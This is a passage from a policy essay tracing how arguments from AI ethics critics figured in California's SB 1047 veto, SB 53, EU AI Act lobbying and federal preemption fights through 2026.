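The industry made a similar complaint months before Lofgren wrote. On 11 March 2024, Chamber of Progress (2024), a trade group that presents itself as progressive, told the State Senate's judiciary committee that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction" about machines run amok, though it said it supported rules against specific harms. Its footnotes cite news reports and a state study of generative AI, but none of the critics. By the end of August, its policy director, Todd O'Boyle, was comparing the bill to *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator* in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024).

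This rules out Lofgren as the origin, but not the critics, who had been calling extinction talk science fiction in newspapers and before Congress for most of 2023. However, the comparison is an obvious one, and prominent scientists with ties to the industry were making it too. Context Fund quotes Ng calling human extinction by AI a "dystopian science-fiction scenario" and LeCun, then at Meta, telling policymakers to ignore "fringe AI doomers". A lobbyist could therefore cite a famous name for this point without citing Bender.

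The letter from a16z on 2 August is better evidence that opponents did not need to cite the critics. Over fourteen pages, the firm's chief legal officer argued that the bill was vague, would hurt start-ups and drive companies out of California, and violated the Constitution by burdening trade between states. He also argued that the law already banned bioweapons and large cyberattacks. In 42 footnotes he cited court cases, statutes, news reports and data on computing power. He cited no AI ethics critic and did not call the risks science fiction. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI also objected on grounds of jurisdiction, because it thought risks to national security were more a matter for the federal government than for a state.

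Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat on Lofgren's committee, had earlier drawn a contrast similar to the one in Lofgren's letter, in an opening statement at the hearing where Bender testified. Foushee (2023), in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, regretted that the debate tended to fixate on dramatic existential risks "based in speculation". She wanted the committee to put bias, privacy, cybersecurity and disinformation first, though she called existential risks legitimate subjects for research.

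At least one Democrat on the committee was therefore making the argument before Bender testified. That weakens the case that her testimony persuaded them, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that they reached the argument on their own. Witnesses normally send Congress their written testimony in advance, and Foushee's staff could have read Bender's. The *Nature* editorial was also four months old. By October 2023 a member of Congress could have found the contrast in a dozen places, many of which got it from the critics. Lofgren's footnotes show which scholars she and her staff relied on when they had to defend the argument in writing, but not where she first heard it.

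## Whether the cited arguments changed the outcome in California

The legislature passed SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 despite Lofgren's two letters citing the critics. The vote was 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, who supported the bill. If the critics' arguments changed the outcome, they did so by influencing Governor Newsom, who vetoed the bill on 29 September.

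### The reasons Newsom gave

Newsom (2024) begins his veto message with the economy, noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He then praises the legislature's other AI bills for responding to "current, rapidly evolving risks", such as deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption at work.

Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 selected models by cost and computing power instead of the danger they posed. He said it ignored whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued something similar in March, but Newsom could have got the point from CalChamber and its allies, whose wording is closer to his. By June they were complaining that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection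 reprinted that passage in *SB 1047*, an analysis for legislators.

His next reason is that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, and a law that covered only the large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". This reason is hard to trace to the critics, because someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy is unlikely to object that a law against it leaves out small models.

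Newsom also disagrees with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and agrees with Wiener that California cannot wait for a major catastrophe before acting. So he does not publicly accept Bender's claim that the danger is imaginary.

The best link between Newsom and the argument about hypothetical risks is a phrase near the end of his veto message, where he writes that the federal AI Safety Institute is developing guidance to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". CalChamber had used the same seven words in August to describe the kind of AI governance that Lofgren supported. Newsom also used Lofgren's contrast in public. At a Salesforce conference on 17 September, he said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024).

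Lofgren's argument therefore very probably reached the governor. It is much less clear that the critics' argument did, because she gave no source for the contrast. Newsom also divided the risks differently. He praised guidance about national security, while Lofgren and her colleagues had counted extreme misuse as a hypothetical risk.

### Whether he meant them

Supporters of SB 1047 thought Newsom's veto message was a pretext. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through it line by line in his newsletter, thezvi, did not believe the passage about small models. Opponents had spent months warning that the bill would crush small developers, and now Newsom was faulting it for leaving them alone. Alexander said nobody wanted a veto on those grounds. Mowshowitz also disputed Newsom's claim that the bill regulated "basic functions", since it set conditions for releasing a model regardless of how people then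 used it.

Both men had just lost, so their disbelief alone is weak evidence. But they were right that Newsom could have asked for a broader bill. Wiener said in KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that the governor's office did not engage with his office while the legislature was considering the bill. Mowshowitz did find one commentator, the policy writer Dean Ball, who took at least some of the message as sincere.

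The veto message also omits a reason Newsom had given twelve days earlier, so it isn't a complete list of his reasons. At the Salesforce conference, he worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as Fortune (2024) reported, but the message never mentions open models.

### Other explanations for the veto

Newsom was most direct about the economy. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he told the conference, adding that a few years of signing the wrong bills could profoundly affect the state's competitiveness. Thad Kousser, a political scientist in San Diego, suggested to KQED that many people in Sacramento lack the technical knowledge to predict what such a bill would do. With so many people in the industry calling the bill dangerous, a veto may have looked safer.

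Many technology companies and investors opposed SB 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and a letter in which the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders wrote that the bill could "kill California tech". The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, though that sum also covered dozens of other policies. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. One of them, Ron Conway, apparently lobbied against SB 1047, but Alexander's account of this relies on anonymous supporters of the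 bill.

Newsom's decisions on other technology bills are better evidence than who his donors were. The day before the SB 1047 veto, his office announced his veto of a bill requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. He had vetoed a similar bill the year before. The Teamsters' union wanted those bills to protect jobs and road safety, and he could reject them without taking a view on whether AI might cause human extinction. He often sided with the industry, but he signed a 2024 bill against addictive social media feeds for children that Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed.

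Pressure from Congress probably mattered too, since Newsom could expect criticism from companies but not from Nancy Pelosi and eight other members of his own party. The critics are most likely to have helped here, because Lofgren cited them. But she had other reasons to oppose the bill. Lovely (2024) reports in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that her district covers much of Silicon Valley, that she had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. These ties don't show that she was insincere, but they make it likely that she would have opposed SB 1047 even if Bender had never testified.

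The worry about open models came more from Fei-Fei Li than from any AI ethics critic. Li wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's shutdown requirement, the "kill switch", would devastate open-source developers. Pelosi and the members of Congress cited her prominently, without mentioning that a16z had invested in her start-up. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) finds her claim partly understandable, because the wording was ambiguous until the final amendments. Mark Surman of Mozilla told Roll Call he still believed that the bill would have shut out people building on open models. Andrew Ng announced the veto with "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

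Some of the opponents' arguments visibly changed the bill. Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. That was false, since perjury requires a deliberate lie, but legislators removed the perjury clause anyway. Anthropic asked legislators to bar the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm was imminent, and they agreed. None of the amendments Brookings describes addressed Lofgren's complaint about hypothetical risks. No amendment really could have, because preventing catastrophe was the purpose of the bill, so her argument was useful only for defeating it.

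In December 2024, Martin Casado of a16z said venture capitalists should not lead the debate on regulation, but he said of SB 1047, "I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). His main objection was to making developers liable.

Newsom said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, the decision was close, and a borrowed argument could have mattered more than in the earlier example, where it accounted for 6 per cent of a veto. Everyone else's arguments could have mattered more too. Fear for the industry is still the best explanation, because it appears in his veto message, his speeches and his other vetoes. The contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical risks probably gave him a respectable way to explain a decision he had other reasons to make.

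### The fate of the anti-discrimination bill

If opponents of SB 1047 sincerely preferred rules on harmful uses of AI, they could have supported one in the same session. Assembly Bill 2930, by the Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered software that makes or strongly influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), companies that built or used such tools would have had to check them for discrimination in advance and every year afterwards. If they found a reasonable risk of discrimination, they would have had to fix the tool before anyone used it.

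People would have had a right to know that software was involved in a decision, to get an explanation and to correct wrong data. When software alone made the decision, they could have asked for another process where technically feasible. Discrimination could have cost a company $25,000 per violation. Bender had asked Congress for many of these measures.

KQED reports that nearly 100 companies opposed the bill, including Pfizer, the insurer Blue Shield of California and the dating company Bumble. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also lobbied against it. This was a reversal for Microsoft. In February, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (2024) had published a statement in which a Microsoft director looked forward to moving the bill ahead.

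In mid-August a Senate committee narrowed the bill to employment decisions to reduce costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Pared to Employment Acts* (2024). State agencies were already drafting rules on that subject, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew the narrowed bill. It went onto the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned (Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024)).

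The trade groups look bad in this comparison. The Consumer Technology Association opposed both SB 1047 and AB 2930. It criticised AB 2930 for covering every automated decision tool and wanted rules for "only those use cases presenting greatest risks", though few uses seem riskier than deciding who gets work or housing. CCIA, which also opposed SB 1047, circulated its *Floor Alert* (2024), in which a business coalition argued that overregulating these tools could prevent them from reducing bias. Google asked legislators to define discrimination by existing law, and kept lobbying against AB 2930 after they largely did so. A company can honestly favour regulating uses and still dislike a particular bill, but these opponents did not unite behind an alternative.

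AB 2930 also fell somewhat short of what advocates wanted. In the spring, Consumer Reports (2024) and its allies asked for stronger enforcement, including a right for individuals to sue. They supported the bill after it was amended, but the American Civil Liberties Union's Californian branch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, were still listed as opponents in July, presumably because they thought it too weak. Consumer Watchdog's *The Tech Bills The California Privacy Agency Has Eyes On* reports that the state's privacy agency also stopped short of supporting it.

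The bill's failure is good evidence of what the companies wanted, but poor evidence of what persuaded Newsom, because the bill never reached him. It also had different opponents from SB 1047. Banks, hospitals and insurers use automated decisions and would have had to pay for the checks, whereas SB 1047 applied to a handful of developers. Industry could evidently stop a major AI bill without anyone calling the harm it addressed hypothetical. But SB 1047 had narrower opposition and got further, so its opponents may have needed more help at the end.

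The controversy over SB 1047 also doesn't easily explain why AB 2930 failed. A nearly identical bill by Bauer-Kahan had failed in committee in 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

Newsom did sign 17 narrower AI bills that year. Some dealt with election deepfakes, and others gave actors control over digital copies of themselves. He signed several on stage at the Salesforce conference, beside the company's chief executive. The new laws regulated present harms, which was a real gain for the critics' side.

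The larger proposals did worse, whatever harm they addressed. A European Union official told CalMatters that AB 2930, SB 1047 and AB 3211 would together achieve most of the aims of the EU's AI Act. All three failed, even though OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe supported AB 3211, a bill on labelling AI-generated content. These failures seem better explained by a general difficulty in passing ambitious AI laws than by California deciding that only present harms were real.

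### Where the critics stood on SB 1047

Alex Hanna, head of research at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, came closest to arguing against SB 1047 on AI ethics grounds. She told CalMatters, in the article that KQED carried, that the bill showed that legislators were focusing too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She would have preferred them to consider banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, and she wanted government standards for discriminatory technology that contractors use. The article quotes her criticising the legislature's priorities but does not quote her asking Newsom for a veto.

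In June, her institute was not among the registered supporters or the listed opponents of SB 1047. Bender had not mentioned the bill when she testified ten months before the vote. Gary Marcus, one of the better-known sceptics, thought the bill had been worth having, mostly as a symbol, and that the veto signalled to Silicon Valley that it could "cause enormous chaos" without having to fix it.

Other people who worked on present harms supported Wiener's bill, SB 1047. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, who had lobbied for Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930, called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047 and also backed AB 2930. The California branch of the Service Employees International Union, the Latino Community Foundation and the National Organization for Women supported SB 1047 too. EFF said it would support SB 1047 if legislators amended it,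 which made it more favorable to that bill than to AB 2930.

Many leaders and members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill. According to Dean Ball, who disliked the alliance, some of the actors did not believe in catastrophic risk. The alliance was roughly the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had hoped for. Alexander was surprised that socialist magazines covered the fight so fairly. Nathan Robinson, the editor of one of them, *Current Affairs*, wrote that he had once thought most claims about AI were hype but changed his mind after using it.

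Many of the organisations that shared the critics' concerns wanted SB 1047 to become law, so the AI ethics field was not united against it.

### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li and two other academics would help him find a better approach. The scholars of marginal risk then did much of the work on the resulting report. Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor's co-author on the 2024 paper on open models, was one of the report's two lead writers. Percy Liang, Daniel Ho and Dawn Song, three of that paper's other authors, were senior advisers, and Narayanan reviewed the draft. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, whose work Lofgren and Eshoo had cited, helped write and edit the report. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, also reviewed it.

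Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend that policymakers "center their calculus around the marginal risk". The influence is much clearer here than anywhere in the veto message. But Bommasani and colleagues use the idea differently from Lofgren and Casado, arguing that evidence includes modelling, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

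They also found that the evidence of risk had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and several companies reported that their models were approaching dangerous skill with weapons or cyberattacks. They recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside testing and a system for reporting incidents. They considered thresholds such as computing power imperfect but often necessary. They left AI's effects on work and the environment to others.

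Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the report, and Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it "much narrower than its predecessor".

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue above $500 million |
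| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No specific ban |
| Emergency shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
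| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, 30 per cent for a repeat | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

Newsom's two main objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold, leaves out small models, and applies whether or not a system is used in a high-risk environment. If those objections had been decisive in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. SB 53 differed mainly in placing a lighter burden on companies. It dropped the requirements to prove they had taken reasonable care, build a way to shut down their models, and pay for audits, and its penalties were far smaller. Anthropic supported SB 53, while CalChamber and CCIA, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, said they would drop their opposition to the new bill if legislators amended it.

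Newsom's demand for empirical evidence is harder to dismiss. A governor who thought the evidence too weak in 2024 could sign a bill in 2025 without contradicting himself, because his own experts had since told him the evidence was stronger. The timing fits this explanation and relief at a cheaper bill equally well.

SB 53 also kept loss of control, which Bender had called fantastical. It defines catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and causing mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases catastrophic risk. These clauses show that the critics had not made loss of control too embarrassing for Californian legislators to mention.

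SB 53 also partly resembles what the marginal-risk scholars argued for. Like SB 1047, it excludes harm from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but under SB 53 the other source must be something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives the same one, and the baseline for judging added risk doesn't rise with every new model.

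The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none. But on 12 September 2025, the day after her committee's hearing on SB 53, Bauer-Kahan held back AB 1018, her third attempt at a law against discrimination by automated decisions. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the technology industry's objections.

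## Which side the critics took in other fights over AI rules

Most AI ethics critics took no position on SB 1047, so the Californian fight is a poor guide to what they do when a legislature considers duties for AI developers. In Europe, the year before Wiener introduced his bill, they took a position close to the opposite of what the companies wanted.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

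The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, based developers' duties on what a system was used for. A tool for screening job applicants counted as high-risk. A model that could screen applicants but also write poems had no fixed use, so its developer had hardly any duties. Technology companies lobbied hard to keep those duties minimal, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) reports that by February 2023 both the Parliament and the member states had put off deciding whether to change this.

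In April 2023, within weeks of the quarrel over the pause letter, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, which urged the EU to regulate these models from the start of their development. Amba Kak helps run the AI Now Institute, a research centre that is very critical of the industry. By the institute's count, more than 50 other individuals and institutions signed the paper.

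They argued that some faults enter a model during development and that customers cannot repair them afterwards. A model that has memorised people's phone numbers and medical documents may repeat them in any product built on it. An employer who buys access to the model cannot inspect the training data, but the developer can. If the law applied only to uses, developers could "profit from a distant downstream application while evading any corresponding responsibility." They also attacked a clause in the member states' draft that would have let a developer avoid its duties by excluding high-risk uses in the instructions.

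The companies' requests are unusually well documented because *Byte by byte* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023) and *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on records that officials had to release under freedom of information laws.

| Question | The April 2023 brief | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| At what stage should the law apply? | From data collection and design onwards | To "the risk of the applications and not on the technology" (Microsoft) |
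| Who carries the strictest duties? | Developers as well as their customers | The business that chooses a high-risk use (Microsoft, Google) |
| Which models should it cover? | Any model that people can adapt to many uses | Only the most capable (Microsoft), and only in high-risk uses (Google) |
| Who should check the models? | Evaluation standards need input from civil society and independent researchers | No reference to independent experts (Microsoft) |
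| What about training data? | Developers must answer for it | No duty to disclose copyrighted material (Microsoft, Google, Meta) |

Gebru and Hanna, who had each either called extinction talk a distraction or complained that it got too much attention, asked for duties on the developers of large models. Their reason was the opposite of the one Andrew Ng later took from Narayanan and Kapoor. Anyone arguing that developers should be left alone could therefore cite some AI ethics critics but not others.

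The companies also did not need to borrow the idea. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI told European officials, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", and said that only some of its uses might be. In November 2023, Arthur Mensch of the French start-up Mistral argued that nobody regulates the programming language C, even though people can write malware in it, so nobody should regulate language models either (quoted in Willison 2023). Ng makes the same argument using the electric motor as his example.

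In the brief, Gebru and her co-authors asked for a definition broad enough to cover even an ordinary statistical model that a welfare office might adapt, so they were not strictly asking for limits on frontier AI. The harms they named were hate speech, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and they also distrusted narrow benchmark tests. A law built to their design would have seemed odd to someone worried about extinction, but it would have required OpenAI and Google to meet obligations before release.

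The critics got part of what they wanted. The Parliament's version of June 2023 dropped the idea that general-purpose systems were high-risk in themselves, which was OpenAI's main request, but it gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties instead. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for."

The companies then fought the shorter list. About 150 European companies signed an open letter complaining of "disproportionate compliance costs", and Lincoln Daily News reported that Yann LeCun also signed it. LeCun had been ridiculing extinction warnings for months, but the letter was mostly about Europe's competitiveness. That autumn France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. Euronews (2023) describes an open letter in which experts urged the three governments not to leave regulation to the companies,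 and Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) made the same case from the perspective of open-technology campaigners. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works mainly on AI's effects on society, even quoted someone from the other camp. Its briefing, *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), cites Yoshua Bengio's surprise at the "giant leap" in what AI systems could do.

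Corporate Europe Observatory also makes the counter-charge that talk of existential risk helped the companies by getting them meetings with politicians and distracting from present harm. The papers it obtained support this a little. In October 2023 negotiators were considering a top tier for models whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood", with regular checks by independent auditors. Microsoft, which seems to have heard about the plan before the public did, promptly asked that the law cover only that tier, which suited its wish to have its other models left alone. But Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier altogether, and compared it to regulating how a factory builds a car when one could crash-test the car. Google's position weakens the counter-charge, because the tier was the main result of the fear that the companies were supposedly using to their advantage.

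Access to officials probably mattered more than anyone's arguments. Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

The duties for general-purpose models survived into the final Act, but companies kept opposing them, and regulation of present harms was under attack at the same time. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that in 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that spells out the duties for general-purpose models unless the code changed significantly. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre, campaigners also complained that a plan to reopen the AI Act and the EU's privacy law came largely from technology lobbyists.

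### Washington's attempts to block state laws

American companies and their allies next tried preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws. In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to President Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". This would have blocked both laws like SB 1047 and laws against biased hiring software.

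That made the moratorium a good test of whether opponents of SB 1047 meant it when they said they preferred rules on specific harms or risky uses. If they did, they should have asked Congress to spare such rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and the R Street Institute had opposed SB 1047, and all three backed the moratorium.

Their reasons were practical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) warned the Senate of a "patchwork" of more than 1,000 state and local bills that would hit small businesses hardest. Most of those bills were never going to pass. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (Field, 2025) cites a count of just over 75 AI measures that states had adopted that year. The Chamber did not mention extinction, speculation or hype. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Alliance for the Future (2025)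 argued that older, technology-neutral laws would still protect consumers.

OpenAI lobbied for a moratorium and gave SB 1047 as an example of what it feared from the states, according to Field. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cited the bill's defeat at a House hearing on 21 May. According to the published House record, he told members that Newsom vetoed a major AI bill "after many congressional Democrats sent letters urging him to reject it." He offered this as a sign that even Democrats saw the danger of state overregulation.

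Bender had testified that talk of thinking machines was a distraction, and Lofgren had cited her in opposing a bill on catastrophic risk. Thierer then cited letters like Lofgren's to argue for suspending state AI laws of every kind, including laws on the discrimination Bender had complained of. This is the closest the national record comes to showing that the critics helped opponents of regulation. But Thierer used almost none of Bender's argument. He cited the letters because Democrats had signed them, and he did not repeat the contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks.

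The critics opposed the moratorium. On 19 May well over a hundred organisations signed a letter to Congress, NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories included Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, the research group Data & Society, civil rights organisations and many unions. Two groups from the safety side also signed: Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for rules on advanced AI.

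The letter is mostly about present harm, such as chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children and biased decisions in healthcare. But one of its lists ends with "aiding in cyber attacks on critical infrastructure or the production of biological weapons." These dangers are nearly the same as the critical harms in SB 1047, which Lofgren and her colleagues had called hypothetical. The letter shows that Gebru's institute could accept such a clause in order to win, though a single clause in a letter with that many signatories doesn't prove that the institute had come to fear bioweapons.

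The signatories told Congress that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill but were united on this one. In 2021, Stix and Maas had hoped for this kind of agreement, but they imagined the two camps supporting a policy rather than blocking one. Blocking is easier because the camps don't have to agree on what the states should do with the power they keep.

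AI Now did not sign that letter, but Kak testified against the moratorium two days later, at the same hearing as Thierer. She described a 14-year-old who killed himself after using a chatbot, scams with cloned voices, and software that had falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. She did not mention catastrophe or attack the people who worry about it. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic criticised the moratorium in June as "far too blunt an instrument", partly because of catastrophic risks, she told Field it was a welcome change to see somebody in the industry take the risk of speaking out. She added that companies could not be "the messiahs of dictating that regulatory agenda".

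By the end of June, the Future of Life Institute and Gary Marcus had also joined the opposition. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) had already told the Senate that no version of the moratorium was acceptable. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the budget bill.

The vote of 99 to 1 would have been lopsided even if neither the ethicists nor the safety advocates had taken part, so their alliance should not get credit for it. A bipartisan group of 260 state legislators had objected to the measure, and so had Republicans such as Marjorie Taylor Greene, who thought states should keep the right to make their own laws. Parents' groups and musicians campaigned against it for their own reasons. Still, if the quarrel of 2023 had left the supporters of regulation unable to work together, one would expect to see that in this fight.

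Preemption of state AI laws came up again within months. The Center for American Progress reports that in November 2025 House Republican leaders considered attaching it to the annual defence bill, and that Trump publicly complained about overregulation by the states. This time more than 250 organisations wrote to Congress. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) repeats the earlier list, from rental prices and civil rights to biological weapons. The attempt failed, and in December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. In it he cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of what he opposed, claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results.

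In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposals for a federal law, again calling for preemption. The Future of Life Institute published the response of its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman. Jones (2026), in *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*, quotes him as saying that AI "ravages families, eliminates jobs, and threatens to replace humans wholesale." The institute's 2023 letter had asked for a pause, and the critics had complained that it overlooked people already suffering harm. By 2026 the institute put families and jobs first. It is hard to tell whether it had learned from the critics or from opinion polls, though Jones stresses the polls.

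The next proposal offered the two camps different things. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

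A safety advocate who cared only about frontier AI might have accepted federal audits in exchange for a three-year freeze on state AI laws, because no state had imposed as much. If the quarrel had really split the two camps, one of them could have settled separately at this point. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little against the "dangers of advanced AI". Unions and consumer groups disliked the freeze. More than 130 organisations asked Congress to reject the draft, arguing in a letter quoted in the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* that only the states are protecting the public from AI. House Democrats had rejected the draft within hours.

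### How deregulators treat the ethics critique

Marc Andreessen, whose firm a16z later fought SB 1047, attacked both kinds of concern in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He dismissed the fear that AI will kill everybody as unscientific and called the movement behind it a cult. He also dismissed worries about hate speech, lost jobs and inequality, and thought efforts to make AI avoid harmful speech would end in political censorship. The list of enemies that Arnold and Toner quote comes from his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, and also includes "trust and safety".

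In a passage of the June essay that sounds like Bender, Andreessen writes that a machine will no more come alive than a toaster will. He could have said this without reading her, and he certainly could not have used the rest of her argument, because she thinks language models are a poor product that people mistake for a mind, while he thinks they will give every child a patient tutor and make the economy boom.

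Deregulators who talk about AI's promise, or argue that America must not lose the technology to China, can hardly also cite Bender, a linguist who calls it a Magic 8 Ball. NVCA (2025), the venture capitalists' association, called AI "one of the most transformative technologies of the 21st century" when it asked for the moratorium, and the Consumer Technology Association called it a "foundational leap". Deregulators can still use the claims that catastrophe is speculative and that researchers should measure the added risk, because both are consistent with AI being powerful. That may be why Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform society, appear in Ng's and Casado's essays, while Bender appears in a Democratic politician's letter.

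David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, has likewise attacked both "doomerism" and laws against algorithmic discrimination. Jones, an opponent, accuses him of breaking a White House promise by helping to kill a child-safety bill in Utah, an accusation consistent with the executive order. If the ethics critique had won the critics any goodwill among deregulators, Colorado's law should have been one of the deregulators' last targets. Thierer, too, told the House that Colorado's governor now regretted the law's complexity.

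Industry groups have lately borrowed more from the topics of AI ethics than from its arguments against extinction warnings. In November 2025 the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from the industry, ran advertisements about protecting children, jobs and intellectual property. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that the advertisements called on lawmakers to pass AI standards that let American companies win.

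The fund's first target was the New York politician Alex Bores, who had written a state bill on AI safety standards. Its spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Bores was a tool of effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of the work on AI catastrophe. Critics such as Gebru had argued for years that this movement and its longtermist wing had too much influence over AI policy, so Vlasto's line may have come partly from them, but by 2025 many people in Silicon Valley were also saying it. The attack also seems to have backfired. Bores was not the frontrunner when the fund attacked him, and the attention helped his campaign. He responded by talking about workers, children and the environment, including jobs and electricity bills, so Vlasto's accusations about science-fiction nightmares didn't match what Bores was saying.

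### The summits, from safety to adoption

Governments have also argued about priorities at a series of international meetings, and the first of these drew the critics' complaint. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it concentrated on the dangers of the most advanced models. Just before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a missed opportunity. They said it shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while giving big technology companies a seat.

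Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made much the same argument in a speech in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether the threat is not existential for an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. This is one of the clearest cases of a senior politician taking up the critics' position, and she did not use it to argue for less government action. In the same speech she announced an American AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that covered both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

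The February 2025 summit in Paris dropped the word "safety" from its title and was called the AI Action Summit. JD Vance, Harris's successor as vice president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry and said that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, which in his party usually means the kind of corrections that AI ethics researchers recommend. He gave America's lead in AI and the jobs it would bring as his reasons, and did not say that governments should deal with discrimination first.

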